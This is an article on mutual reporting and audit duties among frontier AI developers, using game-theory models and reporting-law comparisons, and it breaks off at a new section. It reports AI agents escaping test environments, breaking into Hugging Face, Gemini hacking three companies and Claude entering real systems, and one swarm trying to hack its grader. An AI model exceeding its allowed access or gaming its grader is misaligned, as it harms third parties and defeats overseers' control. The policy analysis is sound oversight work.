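# Reciprocal reporting and audit obligations among AI developers

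## What reciprocal reporting and audit duties are

Reciprocal reporting and audit duties are obligations that competing AI companies would owe one another. Each company would tell the others about dangerous events and findings, and open its safety work to checks. The duties would apply to frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Proposals for such duties multiplied in 2026, after AI systems at several of these companies broke out of their test environments. The term now covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who owes what to whom.

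Anyone designing reciprocal reporting and audit duties must first ask what would let two rival developers rely on each other's promises to be careful when neither can see whether the other is keeping its promise.

For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, so the company's own documents are the only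 evidence for either. Those documents are some evidence, because Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement brings legal risk, and even the newsletter accepts that something moved. But a competitor deciding whether to hold back its own training run would need to know more. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research runs continued during the delay, and Anthropic alone will judge when the security work is good enough to resume.

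### Why competition weakens safety, and why rivals pay for it

Safety work takes staff, computing power and, above all, time. A developer that spends two extra months testing a model delays only its own release, so a rival that skips the testing can reach customers first. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The prospectus is better evidence than his account, because companies have reasons to advertise their sacrifices, but it describes these losses only as possible.

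Whether developers give way to this pressure is harder to establish. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the company's culture puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety. He also alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Some people in the industry think the market encourages developers to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in September that developers already have strong incentives of their own to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes a counter-force, which he calls the race to the top. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they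 turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take an interest in the practice.

That mechanism is plausible, though the only account of it comes from the man who runs it. It is also limited, because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They can read a published safety policy, but they can't tell how many days a company spent testing a model that only its own staff use. So competition probably does the most damage to the parts of safety work that outsiders see least, which reporting and audit duties would let them see.

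One AI developer's carelessness can harm its competitors, because they share the same internet and many of the same suppliers, and an escaped system can reach them too. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code and models, during a security test. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He urged every frontier company to act as though the incident had been its own, since milder versions had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,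 though he gave no calculation for that figure.

Lost trust spreads just as easily. Fladgate reports that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed containment failures, and the political argument had moved from one company's agents to the whole industry. Governments also responded to the industry as a whole. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* describes a statement calling for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. Leaders from 21 countries signed it at first, and nine more countries joined later. Such rules would apply to careful and careless developers alike.

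Some developers don't see new laws as a harm. Amodei is asking for them because, he argues, voluntary measures will never reach everyone. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspects leading companies of "moat digging" when they lobby for regulation and for relief from competition law at the same time, since both could entrench their lead. But for a company that opposes new rules, legislation that follows another company's accident is a harm it could not have prevented.

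Every developer therefore has a reason to want early news of its rivals' failures, but also a reason to keep quiet about its own, because the news would help competitors, plaintiffs and regulators. A mutual duty is meant to get each developer to disclose its own failures in exchange for learning about its rivals'.

### Reporting, testing and audit

These words often appear together, and a contract that muddles them will put the wrong people to work.

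Reporting means telling someone about an event or a finding. It becomes a notification duty when a rule fixes the event or finding to be reported, the recipient and the deadline. The event may be an incident, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits in a way that could have caused harm. The finding may concern a capability of concern, a model ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. Fladgate recounts that on 23 September 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had in June gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. A notification duty would have specified in advance who had to be told, and within how many days of OpenAI finding out.

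Testing means running a model and observing what it does. Under one of four agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones, for signs that they could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A test run by a competing developer is a cross-test.

An audit examines the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The researchers insist that auditors need deep access to non-public information. They would have auditors examine released products, the models a company uses internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. Another of OpenAI's four agreements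 comes close to this kind of audit. While Apollo examines the model itself, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and look for what they miss.

A model may pass its tests while the company leaves its files open to theft, and a company with orderly procedures may still have trained a dangerous model. In practice, assessing the model overlaps with assessing the company. If Apollo finds that a model could deceive its developers, it will go on to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, which is part of assessing the company. The overlap is greatest for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to systems and staff comparable to an employee's. In Amodei's September essay, such evaluators verify that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished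 models. He cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as the precedent.

### Four forms of arrangement

Two rival companies can owe each other the same duty directly. The closest example is a draft agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, covered in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Rai writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) that each company would test the other's commercial models under a legally binding contract. Elon Musk has proposed a wider version, in which competing labs test one another's models before release.

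**Pooling through an industry forum.** Each member shares information with a group and uses what the others have shared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, has run a voluntary exchange among its members since March 2025. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting. The exchange is continuous and runs in several directions, while incident reporting usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after a defined event.

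Under **parallel duties to a common auditor or body**, each developer answers to the same outside organisation and owes its rivals nothing directly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such an organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the self-regulatory body that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. Its tasks would include writing rules for incident reports and accrediting auditors, according to 李's Chinese-language report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a looser arrangement. All six promise to use an external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord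 does not establish a common one.

**Parallel duties to a state** arise when a law requires every developer above some threshold to report or submit to audit, and a public authority receives the results. California and the European Union already have incident-reporting laws for frontier developers. According to a summary by UA.News, Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would add public reports of serious incidents and mandatory audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations.

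In the strict sense, a reciprocal obligation is one that each party owes the others and performs on condition that they perform theirs. Only direct duties are reciprocal by their nature. If OpenAI closed its models to Anthropic's testers, Anthropic would have grounds to close its own to OpenAI's. But if a developer in California fails to report an incident, its competitors must still report theirs.

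Pooling is strictly reciprocal if the forum excludes members that take information without giving any. The Frontier Model Forum's account of its exchange specifies what kinds of information qualify and how recipients may use it, but mentions no minimum contribution. On that description, members share because they expect others to, which is a weaker, more social form of reciprocity.

People have understandable reasons for calling the parallel forms reciprocal. Developers often accept a burden because they expect their rivals to carry it too. Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, then called on governments to make other companies match it, and OpenAI soon indicated support for the same kind of access. The duties may also be worded identically for everyone, but that makes them symmetric, which is a separate property, since two companies can have reciprocal duties while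 owing each other quite different things. Rivals can also learn about each other indirectly, when an auditor publishes its findings.

The distinction determines who can respond to a breach. In a strictly reciprocal arrangement, the injured party can immediately withhold its own safety information. This gives it leverage without a regulator or a court, but leaves both sides knowing less. Parallel duties avoid this retaliation but need someone else with the power and the will to enforce them. The White House accord is voluntary and has no such enforcer.

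Conditional promises also fail when nobody can check the condition. Tech Trenches says Anthropic earlier offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism is harsh, but its logic applies to any reciprocal duty in which neither side can observe the other. A party that wants to stop complying can always say it doubts its rival, and a rival that wants to continue has no way to answer that doubt.

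### The main attempts, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Seven US companies promise the White House that they will share information on AI risks and allow outside testing.
- **July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen developers at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks.
- **March 2025:** Frontier Model Forum members sign their information-sharing agreement.
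- **August 2025:** The European Union's duty to report serious incidents begins to apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of tests on each other's models.
- **September 2025:** California enacts a law under which large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators.
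- **15 September 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.
- **September 2026:** The press reports the unsigned cross-testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
- **9 November 2026:** Ten AI companies and six governments back the Paris call, with pledges on independent testing and early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.
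- **November 2026:** OpenAI announces its agreements with four outside evaluators.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei proposes federal legislation on audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development.
- **3 December 2026:** The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

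For each entry on this list, a designer should ask whether the duties change what developers do or only record what they would have done anyway. The designer should also ask whether the same duty is fair and useful for companies as different as Anthropic, which sells access to its own models, and Nvidia, which signed the same accord but earns most of its money from chips.

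## Working out whether mutual checks would change behaviour

Whether a duty to report or submit to checks changes what a developer does depends on how much the developer would gain by cheating, how likely others are to find out, and how much it would then lose. A standard tool for weighing these factors is the repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each period and can respond to what happened before. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

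### A repeated game between two developers

In a hypothetical example, two developers each choose to be careful or careless in every period. A careful developer runs its safety tests and delays a release if the results are bad. The table shows what a developer earns, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 5 | 1 |

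If one developer is careless and its rival is careful, the careless one reaches customers first and earns 5, while the rival earns nothing. If both are careless, neither gets ahead and both run a higher risk of accidents, so each earns 1.

If the two met only once, each would do better by being careless whatever the other did, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both would then get 1 when they could have had 3. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem for this reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes that passage when arguing for changes to competition law.

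Some evidence suggests that the heads of real developers rank the outcomes this way. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens its analysis with this exchange. The answers didn't commit either man to anything, but they rank mutual restraint above mutual racing, as the table does.

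Now suppose the two developers promise each other to be careful, and agree that a proven breach ends cooperation for good. After a breach, both are careless in every period and earn 1. Whether the promise holds depends on three quantities:

- **d** is the weight a developer puts on the next period. If d is 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.
- **q** is the detection probability, the chance that someone finds and proves a breach in the period when it happens.
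- **c** is the audit cost, which each developer pays in every period while the arrangement lasts.

A developer that was careless for one period would gain 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. It pays for the audit either way, so c does not affect this gain. With probability q the breach is discovered, and the developer then earns 1 instead of 3 − c in every later period, a loss of 3 − c − 1 = 2 − c each time. A loss of one unit in every later period is worth d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d), which is 9 when d is 0.9.

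Staying careful pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

d × q × (3 − c − 1) / (1 − d) ≥ 5 − 3

If nobody finds the breach, the developer faces the same choice in the next period. So if being careless for one period isn't worthwhile, being careless for many periods in a row isn't either.

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, q must reach about 0.12. A developer this patient will keep its promise even if seven in eight breaches go unnoticed, because it would lose so much if the eighth were detected. With d = 0.6, q must reach about 0.74. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 1.11, so no audit is enough, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

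The required q depends far more on the developer's patience than on the audit cost. Quadrupling the audit cost from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the required q for the patient developer only from 0.12 to 0.19, while lowering d from 0.9 to 0.6 raises it sixfold.

### When an audit is worth its cost

To use the formula, a designer has to estimate q both with and without the audit. Even without an audit, q is above zero because employees talk, victims notice intrusions, and journalists investigate.

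With d at 0.9 and no audit to pay for, cooperation holds once q reaches about 0.11. If leaks and victims already bring q to that level, an audit costs each developer 0.2 per period without changing their behaviour. The money is also wasted if the audit can't raise q to 0.12, because the developers will cheat anyway. The audit is worthwhile when it raises q from below 0.11 to 0.12 or more. Each developer then earns 2.8 per period after paying for the audit, instead of 1.

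An expensive audit can do harm by making cooperation less valuable, which leaves developers with less to lose by cheating. With an audit cost of 0.8, an arrangement that would have held at a q of 0.15 without an audit collapses unless the audit raises q to 0.19.

Since q varies a great deal between activities, the designer should apply the test to each one separately. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had every reason to investigate. If a developer skips a test on a model that only its own staff use, there's no victim, and q may be close to zero. An audit of internal use could therefore change behaviour even where an audit of public releases would add little.

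The required q also depends on how often checks take place. Suppose d is 0.9 from one quarter to the next, or about 0.66 from one year to the next. Quarterly checks need a q of 0.12, and four of them would catch a developer that cheated all year about 41% of the time. A single annual check would need to catch it 58% of the time, because a year of undetected cheating brings in more and the penalty comes later. For real developers both d and q are guesses, so a designer should try a range of values and be wary of any arrangement that works only at one end of that range.

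### Trusting the other side enough to start

The 0 in the table is the payoff to a careful developer whose rival cheats. It isn't in the formula, but it affects whether a developer would join.

Suppose the rival might be a developer that will cheat from the first day whatever the penalty. With a q of 0.15, an honest partner would lose 1.2 units per period until it detected the cheating, or about 5 units in total after discounting. If the rival were honest, the partner would gain 18 units. Joining is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an honest rival is above about 22%. Raising q to 0.5 lowers that threshold to 11%, because the honest developer would detect cheating sooner. Checks can therefore help persuade two wary developers to join, as well as keep them honest later.

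Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is more likely when developers gain more from all being careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating a careful rival, and fare worse if all are careless. The fifth condition is trust that others will cooperate.

Some payoff changes reduce the required q more than others. With d at 0.9 and c at 0.2, cutting the reward for cheating from 5 to 4 halves the required q, to 0.06. Lowering the payoff for mutual carelessness from 1 to 0.5 reduces it only to 0.10. So if large customers refused to buy models released without the agreed tests, that might encourage cooperation as much as a better audit would.

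### False alarms and forgiving penalties

Auditors also sometimes find a breach by a developer that complied. Such a false alarm can end cooperation that was working, which makes the future less valuable to everyone. It also weakens deterrence, because a developer that might lose its good standing even if it complies has less reason to comply.

Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a period when both developers complied. The condition becomes:

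d × (q − f) × (3 − c − 1) / (1 − d × (1 − f)) ≥ 5 − 3

If d is 0.9 and c is 0.2, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the required q from about 0.12 to about 0.23. Cooperation between two honest developers would then last only 20 periods on average. At the outset, the arrangement would be worth about 12.4 units more to each developer than mutual carelessness, compared with 18 without false alarms. These figures assume a single 5% risk that covers both developers. If each developer separately faces a 5% risk of false accusation, q must reach about 0.29.

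The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied the same difficulty in cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). A cartel member can't see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats but also when demand is weak. Green and Porter showed that a cartel can survive if its members respond to a low enough price with a temporary price war and then cooperate again. In their model nobody cheats, but price wars still happen, because cheating would be profitable without them.

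The developers could copy this by suspending cooperation for a fixed time after auditors find a breach. If auditors prove half of all breaches and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a suspension of four periods is enough to deter cheating. The arrangement is then worth about 15.6 units, so the milder penalty recovers more than half of the value previously lost to false alarms. If auditors prove only 30% of breaches, the suspension has to last ten periods. Better detection lets the partners resume cooperation sooner, which may be a stronger reason to pay for good auditors than deterrence alone. Real developers would also need a form of suspension that competition law permits.

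### How to pay the auditors

So far q has been a fixed number, but it depends on how hard the auditors look. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, built a model in which paying auditors for each violation they find, an obvious way to motivate them, destroys the market for good auditing.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy their most successful peers. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but has higher costs. A low-quality auditor never catches one. The government funds the auditors without being able to tell the two kinds apart, but companies know which kind they face before deciding how careful to be.

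Suppose the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. When a high-quality auditor arrives, the companies it checks start behaving well. The auditor then has nobody to catch, earns no bounties and can't recover its costs, so it stops investing in quality. The companies notice and become unsafe again. In the long run no auditor invests in quality, and the companies behave as they would with no auditors.

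Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of high-quality work, which is 1 unit in their model. At 1.2 units, many auditors invest in high-quality work and many companies become safer. Mixing this scheme with bounties works less well than using it alone. Bova et al. also say that bounties tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find. In the game above, that would mean more false alarms.

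The result is persuasive on bounties because it follows from the simple fact that successful deterrence leaves no violations to catch. It also applies to less obvious rewards, such as a reputation system that ranks auditors by the violations they have exposed.

The recommended scheme also has weaknesses. There are grounds for taking money back only if somebody independently discovers what the auditors missed. Bova et al. also found that the scheme's benefits shrink when the market has about 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier. Where the risks are low, the scheme can slow down companies that society would prefer to move quickly.

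### When hidden progress breaks the agreement

In the repeated game, a developer is either careful or careless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which two firms choose how fast to develop. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can keep to the pace of safety knowledge or race.

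If two firms can see each other's progress immediately, each can hold the other to an agreed pace by threatening to race forever after any departure from it. As long as that threat is believable, it works exactly when both firms would rather pace together than race together. But even a small loss can deter a firm from slowing down alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows until its racing rival catches up and then resumes racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it races.

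Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's internal progress until it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the lag to build a lead, and by the time the rival responds, the lead is permanent. What follows depends on how dangerous racing is:

- **Low danger:** no agreement to pace can hold, however short the lag.
- **Moderate danger:** an agreement holds only if the lag is below a certain length.
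- **High danger:** an agreement can hold at any lag, because racing would put the cheat's own profits at too much risk.

A check on internal progress would make a difference only in the middle case. This matches the audit test above, although the two models share little beyond the threat of ending cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment. Their reasoning implies that this would make no difference to firms that think the danger is slight. Because the effect depends on each firm's own estimate of the danger, evidence about the risks could help cooperation as much as giving evaluators access.

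Faster detection isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, two firms that would both prefer to stop can keep racing until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long before the other followed. The model also allows for a rival that will never stop.

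Because of that doubt, faster news of a rival's actions can make firms less willing to stop. In one example, a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only 8%. When news travels slowly, both firms might still stop at the same moment. If the average delay falls to just below 2.3 units of time, they no longer would, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other has stopped. Stopping becomes attractive again only when the delay falls to about 0.56. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the problem disappears once each firm puts the chance of a rational rival above roughly 12%, so it arises only under extreme distrust. Two American developers that already test each other's models probably trust each other enough to avoid it, but developers in rival countries may not.

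### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its conduct

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that a race to build the first AI becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, a result that surprised the researchers. In their model, each team can speed up by skimping on safety precautions. More teams and more enmity between them also increase the danger of disaster. According to the EA Forum's entry *ai race*, the model fits any technology in which cutting precautions speeds up development and the first team to finish gets a disproportionate share of the benefits.

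Suppose a team learns that it is two weeks behind the leader, and that a set of safety tests takes three weeks. It then knows that dropping those tests would put it ahead. The leader can work this out too, so it has a reason to drop some of its own tests. If neither knew where the other stood, each would have to decide whether to give up some safety without knowing if that would improve its position.

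Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals' capabilities can either increase or reduce risk-taking. Rivals that discover they are nearly level compete harder and take more risks. If they discover a wide gap, both can compete less hard and take fewer risks, since the lead is secure and the follower can't catch up by cutting corners. On this account, publishing capabilities is most dangerous when the race is close.

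Experimental evidence partly supports the worry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title, which suggests some followers will take risks to catch up. But behaviour in an idealised experiment is weak evidence about a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

These findings are compatible with the case for mutual checks because the two kinds of model concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when a team learns how strong its rivals are. In the repeated game, q is the chance of learning that a rival broke its promise. A developer that learns a rival ran every agreed test does not find out how far behind it is, and it has one less reason to cut its own tests.

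Firms also have their own reasons to reveal their capabilities. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews earlier studies of patent races, which found that a firm may reveal its progress to show strength or to scare cautious competitors into giving up. A duty to report capability scores could give developers a respectable way to do this.

News about failures of control is hard to separate from news about capability. A report that a model broke out of its test environment, for example, also reveals how capable the model is. And if developers have promised to limit their pace, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they need to check each other's capabilities. An evaluator could see a developer's capability data and tell its rival only whether the developer kept within the agreed limit. The rival would then learn what it needs to enforce the promise,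 but much less about how close the race is.

### Where real developers differ from the game

The game has two players, but the industry has many, and some will never sign. Suppose an outsider takes enough business to reduce the payoff from mutual care from 3 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. With d at 0.9 and c at 0.2, the required q rises from 0.12 to 0.21. A small outsider makes cooperation harder but still possible, while a strong one could leave the careful developers no better off than if they had raced.

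The penalty in the game is also harsher than real partners would probably carry out. After a proven breach, both developers would earn more by resuming cooperation than by staying careless forever, so each would have reason to renegotiate. If they expect this, the threat deters less. A suspension of known length is more credible, though it requires a higher q. The two developers in the game are also identical, whereas a real leader and follower may lose quite different amounts from the same delay.

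The most important assumption is that the game continues. Many people in the industry expect it to end when the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system gains a lead that nobody can reverse. Armstrong and colleagues assume something close to this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between countries, instead uses a "winner's advantage" that ranges from 0, where finishing first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

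If the race can end, the threat of future punishment is weaker, because there may be no future in which to punish. With a 10% chance in each period that the race ends before the next, a d of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.81, and the required q rises from 0.12 to 0.26. With a one-in-three chance, q must be 0.74. Above about 42%, even an audit that caught every breach would not deter breaches. If both developers knew which period was the last, neither would have a reason to be careful in it. They would then have nothing to protect by being careful in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

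The prize also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose winning is worth 100 units and one careless period raises a developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The gain from cheating then rises from 2 units to 12, and the required q is again about 0.74, even with d at 0.9. If the careless period raised the chance by fifteen points, no audit could deter cheating.

These figures leave out the danger to the developer that cheats. If a careless winner would probably lose control of what it had built, the prize is worth much less than 100, and restraint may be in its own interest, as in the high-danger case of Fudenberg and Koh. But a developer that expects to win and stay in control has little reason to fear losing its rivals' cooperation afterwards. Mutual checks have the best chance of restraining it while it still thinks the race is several years from ending.

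## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how fast

A reporting duty can make developers more likely to learn of a rival's failure, but under a badly drafted one, important events go unreported or are reported too late. The drafter has to choose which events count, what triggers the duty, when the report is due, who receives it, what it contains, and what the recipients may do with it.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes incident response from information sharing and incident reporting. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of this work, often under great time pressure.

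A duty between rival developers combines reporting with information sharing, because a defined event triggers the notice and competitors receive it. The duty should interfere with incident response as little as possible, since the people who can explain the incident are often the ones trying to stop it.

### Which events count

The narrowest definition covers only serious harm, and California's law, SB 53, comes close to it. Developers must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes death or injury. They must report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception materially raises the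 risk of a catastrophe.

A rule this narrow produces few reports and few disputes, but it also missed the best-known event of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Their reading fits the text, since the attack injured nobody. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, where a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

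The table compares the main duties owed to states, all of which apply only above certain size thresholds.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; harm from a catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California's | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
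| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, from when the developer learns that its model was involved |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

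New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the code details a reporting duty that is binding under the EU's AI Act.

None of the three requires anyone to report to rival developers. California's emergency office will produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require developers to share lessons from an incident with the rest of the industry. A developer could therefore meet every legal deadline while its competitors kept using the same faulty software.

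A wider definition would add near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. GovAI wants the mandatory rules to cover them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Independent Singapore reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has suggested that interested governments begin with a pilot for sharing near-miss reports. One reason to include near misses is that they otherwise stay hidden. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, says nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails, although other companies running similar agents need to know about them.

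The Forum prefers voluntary reporting of near misses because it fears that broad mandatory rules would discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. That fear is reasonable when reports go to an authority that can impose penalties, but less so when they go to rivals under a contract that protects the sender. A drafter could therefore require companies to share near misses with rivals even where the law doesn't require a report to the state.

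The definition could also cover findings, such as a test that reveals a worrying capability. A report at that stage gives rivals time to prepare before anyone is harmed, but it also reveals how strong the sender's model is, which may make a close race more dangerous. A developer could reveal less by withholding the test score and reporting only that the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold and what safeguards the developer had added.

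Even the widest reporting duty between frontier developers would leave out some dangerous systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such an attack need not involve a frontier developer, so none would have to report it. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents.

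### What sets off the duty

A reporting duty can depend on a judgement, such as whether an event materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, or on a fact, such as whether a model entered someone else's computer system. Judgements allow for context, but the company making them has an interest in the answer.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers before release. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had revealed them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). It also said Gemini stopped each time before doing further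 damage.

Google contacted the affected companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, notified authorities. Its reasoning has some force, since a model that stops by itself is less alarming than one that carries on. But a competitor using the same testing firm would have wanted to know that the exercise was connected to the internet by mistake, whether or not Gemini stopped. A factual trigger, such as "a model gained access to a system whose owner had not agreed to it", would have required a notice.

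If the trigger is too sensitive, though, recipients will be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Hacking tests are especially likely to cause this because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate actions in the company's exercises as problematic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. If a monitor had flagged just 1% of those runs and each flag had required a notice, rivals would have received about 1,400 notices.

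The Forum warns that broad definitions can bury serious events in this way, and its director made a similar point to Congress when he asked for channels that favour signal over volume (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Developers can avoid this by sending immediate notices only for a short list of facts and putting lesser events in a quarterly summary. Events with the same cause can share a notice. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, all caused by the same mistaken internet access, so one notice would have been enough.

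The Forum also wants the developers who must report to help write the definitions. They know what their own records can show, but they benefit from narrow wording. To counter this, an outside evaluator could check a sample of unreported events each year and propose changes where the definitions missed something important.

### When the clock starts

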